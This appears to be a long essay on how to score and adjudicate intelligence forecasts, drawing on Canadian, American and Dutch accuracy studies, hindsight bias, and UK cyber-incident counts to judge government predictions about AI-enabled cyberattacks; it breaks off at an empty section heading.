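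The agency could also test whether analysts forecast better in numbers than in words. Friedman and colleagues couldn't test this directly because everyone in the tournament had to give numbers. An agency could randomly assign half its analysts to publish percentages and the other half to publish words, then compare the two groups' private estimates. Publishing percentages would have some precedent, since the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with numerical probabilities in 1976.

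## How accurate intelligence forecasts were when researchers scored them

Researchers have scored forecasts by one group of Canadian analysts who privately recorded a numerical probability for each. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which informs the Canadian government about developments abroad. Alan Barnes, who ran their division, had followed Sherman Kent in giving each probability word a number. "Very unlikely" meant 10 per cent and "almost certain" meant 90. The analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports, but ministers and officials saw only the words, as David Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options.

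*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. Barnes was already tracking which forecasts came true when he met Mandel, who offered to do the statistics.

### From reports to scores

The analysts and their managers had sorted every judgement into one of three types: plain forecasts, explanations of past events, and forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". Mandel and Barnes kept only the plain forecasts and counted a forecast once if a report repeated it. They dropped forecasts whose wording, such as "could" or "might", had been too vague for the analysts to assign a probability. Two experts from outside the division looked up what had happened, and Mandel and Barnes left out the forecasts whose outcome was unclear.

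| Stage | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without conditions | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a recorded number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts left after removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. In 94 per cent of them, the analysts gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that did not. Their average Brier score was 0.074. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240, which gives the analysts a skill score of 0.69. Their forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier research. Mandel warned in Policy Options that the two studies differ in too many ways for a quick explanation of the gap.

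Senior analysts, most of whom had more than four years' experience, were better than junior analysts at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't (discrimination). Given a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for junior analysts. The same measure was 97 per cent for forecasts that experts rated as easier and 91 per cent for harder ones.

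Calibration was good, with a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between the stated probability and the share of events that happened. The gap arose mostly because the analysts were underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50%. They were most underconfident about hard questions, where people are usually overconfident, and about the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers.

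Mandel and Barnes also point out that few forecasts were between 40 and 60 per cent, which suggests that the analysts were not hedging to protect themselves. But this may partly be because the study excluded 372 forecasts that had no number. An analyst who was unsure could write "might" and not record a number.

Barnes had a stake in the results because he had managed the analysts, and he also decided which of them counted as senior. But the outside experts judged the outcomes, which matters more, and they agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

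### The forecasts nobody could score

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had suggested that the Canadian questions might have been easy, like predicting the weather in Phoenix. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tried to answer this with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. This time they translated the analysts' probability words into numbers themselves, and they again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

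They gave two reasons, neither conclusive, for thinking that easy questions didn't explain the results. The reports' key judgements, which are supposed to be the important ones, scored as well as the rest. Forecasts of 5 per cent or less, or 95 per cent or more, which ought to be the easiest, had worse discrimination than the less certain ones. But key judgements can also be easy to get right, as the NCSC's 2025 assessment shows, and no outside forecasters answered the same questions for comparison.

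The larger study also had more forecasts that were too imprecise to score directly. The researchers could turn the wording of 2,013 forecasts into probabilities, but not that of the other 1,609, or 44 per cent. In one test in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they gave each imprecise forecast a probability of 50 per cent, and the full set still did much better than several kinds of guessing.

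Even so, vague forecasts can make a large difference to a score. If the 2,013 usable forecasts had the same average Brier score as in the 2014 study, 0.074, adding 1,609 forecasts at 50 per cent, each with a penalty of 0.25, would raise the average to 0.15. This may still understate the error, because a minister who reads "could" as a strong warning may be off by much more than 50 percentage points.

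The 2014 study's results depended less on these choices. Its average score rose from 0.074 to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included forecasts with unclear outcomes, and to 0.097 when they gave vague forecasts a probability of 50 per cent. But the 94 per cent figure covers only the forecasts they could score. About 61 per cent of all 2,315 unconditional forecasts are known to have pointed the right way.

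Any agency that claims a good record should publish the share of its forecasts that nobody could score. Otherwise it can make its record look better by writing "could" whenever its analysts are unsure, since forecasts worded that way can't be scored.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and reanalysed the data. Accuracy was high, and the analysts were underconfident, whether or not they had given numbers. However, accuracy fell substantially if readers interpreted the probability words themselves. Mandel and Irwin recommend printing the numbers.

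### Correcting for underconfidence

If an agency knows that its analysts are underconfident, it can push their probabilities towards 0 or 100 before publishing them. Mandel and Barnes tried this in 2014 with a standard formula:

t = fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the analyst's probability, t is the corrected probability and a sets the strength of the correction. If a is 1, the probability stays the same. The best value of a for the Canadian forecasts was 2.2, which turns 60 per cent into 71, 75 into 92 and 25 into 8, and leaves 50 unchanged.

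The correction cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. It doesn't affect discrimination, because the forecasts stay in the same order, so the average Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060. Mandel and Barnes also tried a simpler version that used only the numbers on the division's own scale, and it cut the gap to 4.6 points. In that version, an analyst's 60 per cent became 75, for example, and 75 became 90.

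But the simpler version also turns 90 per cent into 100. A single miss would then bring an infinite logarithmic penalty, and a minister would have been told that the event was certain. Mandel and Barnes also chose the strength of the correction using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so it would probably help less with new ones. Readers who have learned that an agency is too cautious may already be adjusting its forecasts in their heads, so forecasts that had already been corrected would be adjusted twice.

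Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction, which can make a score worse. For example, the NCSC rated fully automated attacks "unlikely". If that is read as 30 per cent, the Canadian formula would lower it to 13 per cent. If an adjudicator then ruled that such an attack had happened, the Brier penalty would be 0.75 instead of 0.49.

*The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) scored 105 assessments from a training course for military analysts in the Netherlands. The average Brier score was 0.185, and the forecasts explained only 24 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The trainees were overconfident when they gave a probability of 50 per cent or more. Only 28 per cent of the events they rated as 50-50 happened. The Canadian correction would therefore have made their higher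 forecasts worse. The trainees had only public sources and a few weeks, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate experienced Dutch analysts are.

Manger and van der Weide also tested whether better-reasoned reports made better forecasts, using seven of the nine American tradecraft standards to mark the reasoning. Reports with successful predictions had clearly higher marks than those with failed ones, although about a quarter of the successes came from poorly reasoned reports. The link between the marks and the Brier scores was weaker. Marks for describing sources, separating facts from assumptions and considering alternatives had no significant relationship with the Brier score, which weakens the case for using those standards as a substitute for scoring forecasts.

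### American reports and the prediction market

American intelligence agencies don't usually keep private records of the probabilities behind their forecasts, so researchers have had to infer them from the text. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) did this for ten documents, including the public key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative reports. The forecasts were reasonably calibrated and only slightly overconfident, although the researchers had expected to find that analysts had an illusion of accuracy. Readers thought the documents gave 34 events an 80 per cent chance, and 28 of those events happened.

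A later American study, Stastny and Lehner (2018), *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, was less favorable to intelligence reports. It compared them with a prediction market that the agencies ran internally. Officials used points to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the share price served as the group's probability estimate. Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them on the market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability implied for each question, though most questions had only two or three readers.

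The market was more accurate than the reports. Its probabilities missed the outcome by 0.302 on average, where 0 is perfect, while the probabilities readers inferred from the reports missed by 0.416. Traders had newer information, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the market was still more accurate when readers adjusted their probabilities for recent events, and its lead was smaller after long delays, when traders had the most new information.

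Stastny and Lehner thought the wisdom of crowds might explain the result. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, disagreed, because the five readers had also given forecasts of their own. These are the average Brier scores he calculated from the same data:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
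| Numbers readers inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers, working alone, were about as accurate as the whole market before they read the reports. They were even more accurate afterward, though their lead over the market could be due to chance. So the study doesn't show that a crowd was needed to beat the reports.

None of these scores is impressive. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering "no" to every question would have scored about 0.18, roughly the same as the market. The market's probabilities and those that readers inferred from the reports were both much too high overall. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to rate at around 70 per cent, eight happened.

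### What the dispute says about inferring numbers

Mandel's more serious objection is that the inferred numbers may not reflect the reports at all. Each reader gave a personal forecast, then read the report and tried to give only the number it implied. Mandel doubts that anyone can put aside a number they have just written down. The readers' own forecasts and their inferred numbers correlated at 0.52, and readers whose own forecasts were less accurate also inferred less accurate numbers from the reports.

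Even perfect readers would probably show some correlation between their own forecasts and the numbers they inferred from a report, because sensible analysts and sensible reports often agree. Stastny and Lehner had partly avoided this problem by comparing different readers of the same report. A reader's own forecast and inferred number were both above or both below the average inferred number 61 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would suggest no bias. This suggests that readers' own views had some influence on the numbers they inferred, but probably less than Mandel's correlation implies.

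The reports were also unclear. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' inferred probabilities differed by at least 50 percentage points. Averaging them gives a probability that perhaps nobody believed, including the people who wrote the report. Even readers who broadly agree can differ consistently. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) found that one reader's inferred probabilities averaged 71 per cent and another's 62 per cent on the same kind of task.

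Stastny and Lehner can fairly reply that a report is not clear enough if experienced analysts misread it, whatever its authors meant. Even so, a checker who has to infer numbers from a report's wording should use several readers who have not made their own forecasts, and should publish how much those readers disagreed.

In 37 cases, readers revised their own forecasts away from the probability the report seemed to imply, and 32 of the new forecasts were more accurate than the old ones. A report's analysis can apparently help readers even when its forecast is wrong, which supports judging reports by more than their scores.

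### How far the results apply to AI threats

These scores mainly cover forecasts about the politics of particular regions. They don't directly measure how well agencies forecast cyberattacks or new technology, and there are several reasons to expect forecasts about AI to be less accurate.

Regional analysts can draw on decades of history, so they have a fair idea of how often threats between two hostile governments lead to war, and they will often be right to predict that little will change. The NCSC's analysts had no such record for AI agents, and predicting little change would have been a bad way to forecast what the models could do.

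The Canadian forecasts in the 2014 study also had shorter deadlines, about a year at most, compared with about two years for the NCSC's assessments. Mandel and Barnes found no difference in discrimination between forecasts of less than six months and longer ones. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the same is true at two years. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage even in short-range forecasts. AI may be one of those topics.

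Outcomes are also harder to establish for AI threats. Newspapers report wars and elections, yet a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numerical probabilities still had no clear outcome. Hackers try to hide what they did, and a victim may never learn whether AI was involved. If nobody detects an attack, a checker will probably record that it didn't happen, which makes low probabilities look more accurate than they were and high ones less accurate.

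The Canadian results are good evidence that intelligence analysts can forecast, but much weaker evidence that any particular judgement about AI is right. It is also unclear which way to adjust such a judgement, because the Canadian analysts were too cautious, the American reports seemed to predict too many events, and the Dutch trainees were overconfident about what they thought likely. Until someone scores a few hundred of the NCSC's own forecasts, its readers have no good reason to treat its "unlikely" as anything other than 25 to 35 per cent.

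## Who decides that a warning came true

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide whether the event happened. In the Canadian studies, experts from outside the forecasting division did this. For most warnings about AI, nobody has that job. Officials, journalists and readers form an opinion once the news is out, often without rereading the assessment. Psychologists have found several reasons to distrust opinions formed this way.

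### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He gave Israeli students a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying how the event had ended. Each got a different ending, so three of the four read something false.

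Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in all of them students rated an outcome as more likely if they thought it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

The students also judged the evidence differently. They had read that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won considered this important, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won considered it rather irrelevant. Someone who rereads an old AI report after a big cyberattack may similarly find great significance in a remark that few people noticed at the time.

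Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students had to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated, just before Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various results were. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

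Later evidence is less consistent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work, of which one, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found that people who knew the outcome could correct for that knowledge. Their average estimate fell from 59 to 49 per cent when the researchers asked them to judge as if they did not know it. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people rated outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards, the opposite of the usual effect, although their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened. A checker should therefore rely on written forecasts, not on what anyone remembers predicting.

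Hindsight bias can make almost any forecaster look better or worse than they were. After an attack, an analyst who gave it a 30 per cent chance seems to have missed the obvious, and one who gave it 90 per cent seems only to have stated the obvious. An analyst who wrote only that it "could" happen may get credit for foreseeing it.

### Excuses for failed forecasts

Forecasters also have beliefs and reputations to protect. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and count evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, helps them explain away failed forecasts. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalled how American experts reacted to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Liberals had feared that Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, and conservatives had thought that it would never change. Nobody had predicted such radical reforms, yet virtually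 everybody felt that they had been right. Conservatives, for example, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to transform.

Tetlock studied such reactions systematically in his project on political experts, published in 2005. The project collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over nearly two decades. Once the forecast deadlines had passed, Tetlock asked experts what they made of the results. Those who had been wrong tended to say that only the timing was off, that the event had almost happened, or that a shock from outside politics had upset a sound forecast. Some said they had made the right mistake, since it was safer to overestimate a danger than to miss it. Experts were more willing to say that they had almost been right than that they had almost been wrong.

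Some of these excuses are true. Someone who predicted that Quebec would vote to leave Canada in 1995 was almost right, because 49.4 per cent of voters chose to leave. But a checker who gives credit for that near miss must also take credit away from those who predicted that Quebec would stay, because they were almost wrong. The simplest fair rule is to make no allowances and to score many forecasts, so that lucky and unlucky near misses should roughly cancel out.

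### A forecast that confirms itself

A badly worded assessment can cause the same problem even when nobody makes excuses. In January 2024, the NCSC wrote that more numerous, complex and damaging cyber operations "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". It had already predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. On this reasoning, any such increase would itself show that AI was the cause.

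Attacks can increase for many reasons besides AI, such as a war, a new criminal gang or a fall in the price of stolen passwords. Suppose a checker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that attackers are using AI effectively. If attacks had a 90 per cent chance of increasing if they were, and an 80 per cent chance if they were not, an increase should raise the checker's probability only to 53 per cent.

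An unchanged number of attacks wouldn't clearly count against the forecast either. The analysts also wrote that defenders' use of AI would offset its effect on the threat, so a believer in the forecast could say that attackers had used AI and defenders had cancelled out the effect. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* quotes an ancient example of this reasoning from Tetlock's book. The Roman physician Galen said that everyone who drank a certain remedy recovered, except those it didn't help.

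The NCSC may have meant only that an increase would be one sign among several. The same assessment also allows a better test, because its table of uplift predicts that AI will help novices a lot with phishing but not at all with moving around inside a network. If novices got much better at phishing and no better at moving around a network, that would be fair evidence that AI was the cause. If they improved equally at both, the cause would more likely be something else.

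Readers can easily skip this sort of test. An article about the NCSC's 2025 assessment on the trade website ISMS.online refers to "having seen many of the NCSC's predictions come true", but doesn't say which ones or give evidence for any of them. It quotes the new assessment on how attackers already use AI, but that comes from the agency that made the predictions. It also quotes the head of a security company and an adviser who recommends buying AI-powered threat intelligence, and neither says which forecasts were right.

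The article appeared around June 2025, when the earlier assessment's two-year period had about seven months left. A forecast that something will happen can't fail until its period ends, so anyone who checks early can find successes but no failures.

### Strict and lenient verdicts on two expired reports

The deadlines of two older reports have passed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023. It gave no probabilities and described its scenarios as "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so giving it a Brier score would be unfair. But many people have treated the scenarios as predictions, and a checker can still ask which of them happened.

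The other report, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* (October 2023), uses the British probability yardstick. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, credits a companion report to the Government Office for Science but names no author for this one, so it is unclear who would answer for its mistakes.

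For a strict verdict, every part of the event must have happened by the deadline, with public evidence that AI was involved. A lenient verdict accepts an example that is partial, late or only probably due to AI. Here are three claims from each report:

| Possible event | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: AI writes personalised phishing messages | Cannot be decided | Happened |
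| 2018: AI helps hackers adapt and avoid detection | Did not happen | Happened late |
| 2018: Realistic fake videos show leaders making inflammatory remarks | Did not happen | Happened |
| 2023: AI fully automates hacking ("unlikely") | Did not happen | Happened late |
| 2023: Open models overtake the best commercial ones ("highly unlikely") | Did not happen | Happened on some tests |
| 2023: AI makes eight kinds of crime more frequent and sophisticated ("highly likely") | Cannot be decided | Happened |

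The phishing claim is hard to settle because, as Brundage and colleagues noted, it can be difficult to tell whether AI or a person was behind an email campaign. They cited a survey in which 62 per cent of people at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within a year, and that prediction would be just as hard to check. A lenient checker could accept the NCSC's statement that attackers were "already using AI" for phishing, although the statement came eleven months after the deadline.

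By February 2023, there was no well-documented case of criminal hackers using AI to adapt to a target's defences. Eight months later, the UK Government still described experiments in using AI to find weaknesses and evade detection as "significantly less mature" than AI phishing. The lenient verdict relies on the attacks of 2026, so it is a clear example of the argument that "only the timing was off".

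Whether a warning about deepfakes came true can depend on how strictly the checker reads its adjectives. In April 2018, BuzzFeed released a fairly realistic deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, but its makers said openly that it was fake and meant it as a warning. In March 2022, somebody circulated a malicious but crude deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. A strict checker requires a video to be both malicious and highly realistic, while a lenient one accepts either quality alone.

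The British claim about open models, which anyone can download and run, is the most borderline of the British claims. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, R1, and reported that it narrowly beat OpenAI's o1 on some mathematics tests. If "by 2025" means before the year began, R1 came out three weeks too late to count. If it means by the end of the year, the verdict depends on whether scoring higher on a few tests makes a model "more capable".

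The crime claim contains 16 claims, because the analysts wrote that criminals' use of AI would "highly likely" make eight kinds of crime, from ransomware to voice cloning, both more common and more sophisticated. If each of the 16 had an 85 per cent chance of coming true and they were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would be only 7 per cent. They are not independent, but a strict checker would still need evidence on every one, and nobody has measured how much AI added to each. A lenient checker would need only a few examples, or perhaps a summary such as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026), which mentions "increasing and emerging concerns" about deepfakes and cyberattacks, although concern about a crime doesn't show that it has become more common.

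The choice of standard decides which report looks better. Under the strict standard, none of the three events the 2018 report warned about definitely happened, and the British analysts have an excellent average Brier score of 0.06 on the two claims that can be decided. Under the lenient standard, all three events happened and the British score is 0.41, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent. Leniency favours people who warned that something would happen over people who said that it probably wouldn't. A checker who excuses the 2018 report for being a few years early must also count the automated attacks of 2026 against the British analysts, which seems harsh because their forecast ended in 2025.

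Six claims are also too few to judge either report, and a different selection would have given different results. For example, Brundage and colleagues also warned that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people. In 2019, a British energy company's insurer said that fraudsters had used it to imitate an executive's voice and steal €220,000.

### A fairer procedure

Checkers should extract every judgement in the document so that they don't choose only the claims that suit them. Many will be trivial or repeated. The 2023 British report uses "almost certainly" ten times, three of them for the claim that unanticipated threats or risks will emerge. Checkers should list that claim once and mark it as impossible to get wrong. They should also split compound claims, like the one about crime, and list vague ones as unscorable. For example, the statement that criminals would be "less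 likely" to create novel malware with AI is unscorable because it lacks a comparison.

The checkers should then write resolution criteria before they look at any evidence. This is difficult for an old report, because anyone qualified to write the criteria has probably read news about what happened since. One solution is to have someone who knows little about recent attacks write them, seeing only the report and its date. Another is to write a strict and a lenient version of each criterion, as above, and publish the scores for both.

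At least two adjudicators should apply the criteria separately, without knowing the stated probability. Adjudicators who know that analysts called an event almost certain may look harder for signs that it happened. Someone else should therefore rewrite each judgement as a neutral question. For example, "AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025" becomes "Did AI fully automate hacking by the end of 2025?"

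The checkers should report how often the adjudicators agreed, with an allowance for luck. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two adjudicators who each answer "happened" 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of judgements by chance. If they agree on 90 per cent, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa suggests that the criteria are unclear or that the evidence is poor.

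Adjudicators also need to be able to answer "cannot be decided", or they will have to guess. But leaving undecided cases out of the score can hide a bad record. Suppose an agency makes 20 judgements, and the 15 that can be decided have an average Brier score of 0.05. If the agency gave each of the other five a 95 per cent chance, its score on all 20 could be anywhere from 0.04, if all five happened, to 0.26, if none did. Adjudicators should publish both the best and worst possible scores.

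Finally, somebody should look for evidence against each verdict and record where they looked. If the adjudicators think that AI made phishing more effective, this person might look for companies where staff fell for fewer phishing emails, or for campaigns that worked equally well without AI. The record matters because finding no AI-written malware is much stronger evidence if a laboratory examined ten thousand samples and could have recognised it than if nobody examined any.

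### When the forecaster also counts

An agency that both makes forecasts and judges them has a conflict of interest. The NCSC predicts how AI will affect cyberattacks, then collects reports of attacks, counts the serious ones and decides which to describe publicly as involving AI. Even honest staff can bias the results, because an investigator who expects to find AI will look for it more carefully, and the agency's own warnings create that expectation. A victim who has read the warnings may also be more likely to report that AI was involved.

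The agency can reasonably reply that only it can see the classified evidence. Intercepted messages might show that a foreign intelligence service used AI in an attack whose public traces look ordinary. Outsiders would then wrongly mark a forecast of such an attack as a failure or leave it undecided. Outsiders also have their own interests, since a security company may want to sell protection against AI, and a well-known sceptic may have predicted that the threat would come to nothing.

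Secrecy is a good reason to have people with security clearance judge the outcomes, but it doesn't justify letting the forecasters do it. The government could use cleared adjudicators from another department, or Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already oversees GCHQ, could appoint them. The adjudicators could publish their verdicts, their rate of agreement and the share of undecided cases without revealing any secrets.

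A cleared team and a team using only public sources could also judge the same 50 forecasts, to show how much difference the secret evidence makes. If they agreed on nearly all of them, outsiders could score the rest with some confidence. If the cleared team found many more successes, the NCSC would have evidence that public checks underrate its forecasts, though readers would have to trust the cleared team about what it had seen.

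## What a reported rise should be compared with

A forecast that cyberattacks will increase may be uninformative even if adjudicators agree that they did, because attacks might have increased anyway. Suppose attacks on hospitals have risen in eight of the past ten years. Anyone could then give a rise next year an 80 per cent chance without knowing anything about AI. If an analyst says 95 per cent every year for the next ten years, and attacks rise in eight of them, the analyst's Brier score is 0.183. Saying 80 per cent every year would have scored 0.160, which is lower and therefore better, so the analyst's skill score against that baseline is negative.

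A forecast that AI will increase attacks is harder to check because doing so requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI. If attacks were growing by 10 per cent a year and then grow by 12, the simplest estimate of AI's contribution is the extra two percentage points. That estimate assumes growth would have stayed at 10 per cent without AI, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

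A checker has to choose a baseline, preferably before the outcome is known. The simplest is no change, which assumes that next year's count will equal this year's. A trend baseline assumes that the count will keep changing as it did last year. A checker can also use the average for a comparable group, such as other countries, other kinds of attack or the same country in earlier years.

### Britain's incident counts

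The NCSC publishes its three incident counts for each 12-month period from September to August. The figures below come from its *Annual Review 2024* (2024) for 2022 to 2024, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) for 2025, and Constantin for 2026.

| Year to August | Reports | Cases needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,226 | 355 | 62 |
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
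| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The NCSC attributed the 2023 jump in reports to a change in how it collected data, so the 2022 figure is not comparable with the later ones. Only five of the table's other eleven year-to-year changes are increases. So "attacks will increase" was a less safe forecast than it sounds, at least by these measures.

The count of nationally significant incidents is the strangest series, because it more than doubled in 2025 and then fell by 61 per cent. According to Insurance Times, the category covers attacks that have a serious impact on a large organisation or on government, or pose a considerable risk to essential services. Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* noted that the 2025 increase came without an increase in calls for support. The share of cases that staff rated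 nationally significant rose from 21 to 48 per cent, then fell to 24. Some attacks in 2025 were certainly severe, including those on the retailers Marks and Spencer and Co-op, but a few famous cases can't account for 115 extra incidents. Either many more attacks were serious or staff graded them more severely. The NCSC could find out by having the same people regrade a random sample of cases from all three years.

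The incidents also come in clusters. In the year to August 2024, six of the 89 nationally significant incidents came from attackers exploiting two newly discovered software flaws. A single serious flaw can therefore raise the count noticeably, so not every incident is separate evidence of a trend.

Readers who rely on summaries can get the growth rate wrong. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) wrote that "highly significant" incidents, the most serious group, had increased by 50 per cent "for the third consecutive year". Advania's *NCSC Annual Review 2025* gives the yearly counts as 1, 4, 12 and 18. The count rose each year, but only the last increase was 50 per cent.

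The period a figure covers can also be unclear. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported that the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. That is equivalent to 480 a year, yet the agency counted only 337 cases of all kinds in the year to August. The 200 incidents probably covered a longer period or were counted differently. The headline also attributed all 200 to hostile states, while the article attributed about three quarters of such attacks to them.

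### How the verdict changes

In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years. The last full reporting year before the forecast ended in August 2023, and the last to finish within the forecast period ended in August 2025. Using 2026 instead shows how much depends on the end date:

| Count | Change from 2023 to 2025 | Change from 2023 to 2026 |
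|---|---|---|
| Reports | −14% | −9% |
| Cases needing support | +16% | −9% |
| Nationally significant | +229% | +29% |

A checker could thus conclude either that attacks fell slightly or that they more than tripled, depending on the measure. Reports, the closest match to "volume", fell, while nationally significant incidents, which are closer to "impact", rose. None of these changes shows what effect AI had. Without it, reports could have fallen further, and the big attacks of 2025 could still have happened.

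*Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026) found that British organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) between July and September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. But ransomware reports to the ICO fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 752 in 2024 and 620 in 2025, and there were 321 in the first nine months of 2026.

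Some of the fall in ransomware may reflect how it is defined. The NCSC noted in 2024 that some gangs had stopped encrypting data and now only threatened to publish it. It is unclear whether the ICO counts such cases as ransomware. Extortion appears to be rising, judging by the websites where gangs name their victims, though companies that pay quickly may never appear there. Martin also reported that most of the new incidents were in the ICO's catch-all "other" category, so the figures can't confirm some security firms' claim that AI is causing the surge.

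Baselines help to put a single year in perspective. Here is what each would have predicted for the year to August 2026, using the three previous years as the comparable group:

| Count | No change | Same change as last year | Average of 2023 to 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,727 | 1,497 | 1,896 | 1,831 |
| Cases needing support | 429 | 428 | 410 | 337 |
| Nationally significant | 204 | 319 | 118 | 80 |

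The average came closest each time, although one year and three related counts are too little evidence to say that it usually would. It did especially well on nationally significant incidents, because an extreme year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. A minister who had introduced a new defence in autumn 2025 could claim credit for preventing 124 serious attacks, the difference between 204 and 80, but the fall is only 38 when measured from the average.

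### Why a count can rise

For attacks that use AI, the recorded number depends on five things:

Recorded AI attacks = attacks × share using AI × share detected × share reported × share labelled as AI

Suppose attackers behave the same way for two years, but the share of attacks that are detected, the share of those that are reported, and the share of those that are blamed on AI each grow by a fifth. The recorded number will rise by 73 per cent. To tell whether the threat grew, a checker has to separate any increase in attacks from these three changes.

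Researchers can measure the number of attacks with decoy computers that they keep on the internet, unchanged from year to year. If attackers probe the same decoys twice as often, neither reporting rules nor better detection elsewhere can explain the increase. But decoys mostly attract indiscriminate attacks, so they would miss a careful operation against one power company.

In 2024, Britain's NCSC sent 542 tailored notifications to organisations about incidents affecting them, up from 258 the year before. Almost half warned of early signs of ransomware, so the victims could remove the malware before the attack itself. Better detection of this kind may raise the official count of known attacks while lowering the count of serious ones.

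The clearest example of a change in recording is from 2023, when reports rose by 64 per cent, from 1,226 to 2,005, while cases needing support rose by less than 5 per cent. A law requiring more companies to report attacks could cause a similar jump. Agencies can prevent confusion by counting under both the old and new rules for a year.

Changes in how investigators label attacks are probably the biggest problem for claims about AI. The NCSC's report of more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 is hard to interpret by itself because investigators may now be looking harder for AI. If AI played a part in 200 attacks in each of two years, and investigators recognised it in 50 the first year and 100 the second, the official count would double. An agency could check for this by asking the same investigators to look for AI use in 100 random cases from 2023 and 100 from 2026, with the dates removed.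 Some of the older logs will no longer exist, and details of the software may give away the year, but even a rough comparison would be useful.

### Databases of AI incidents

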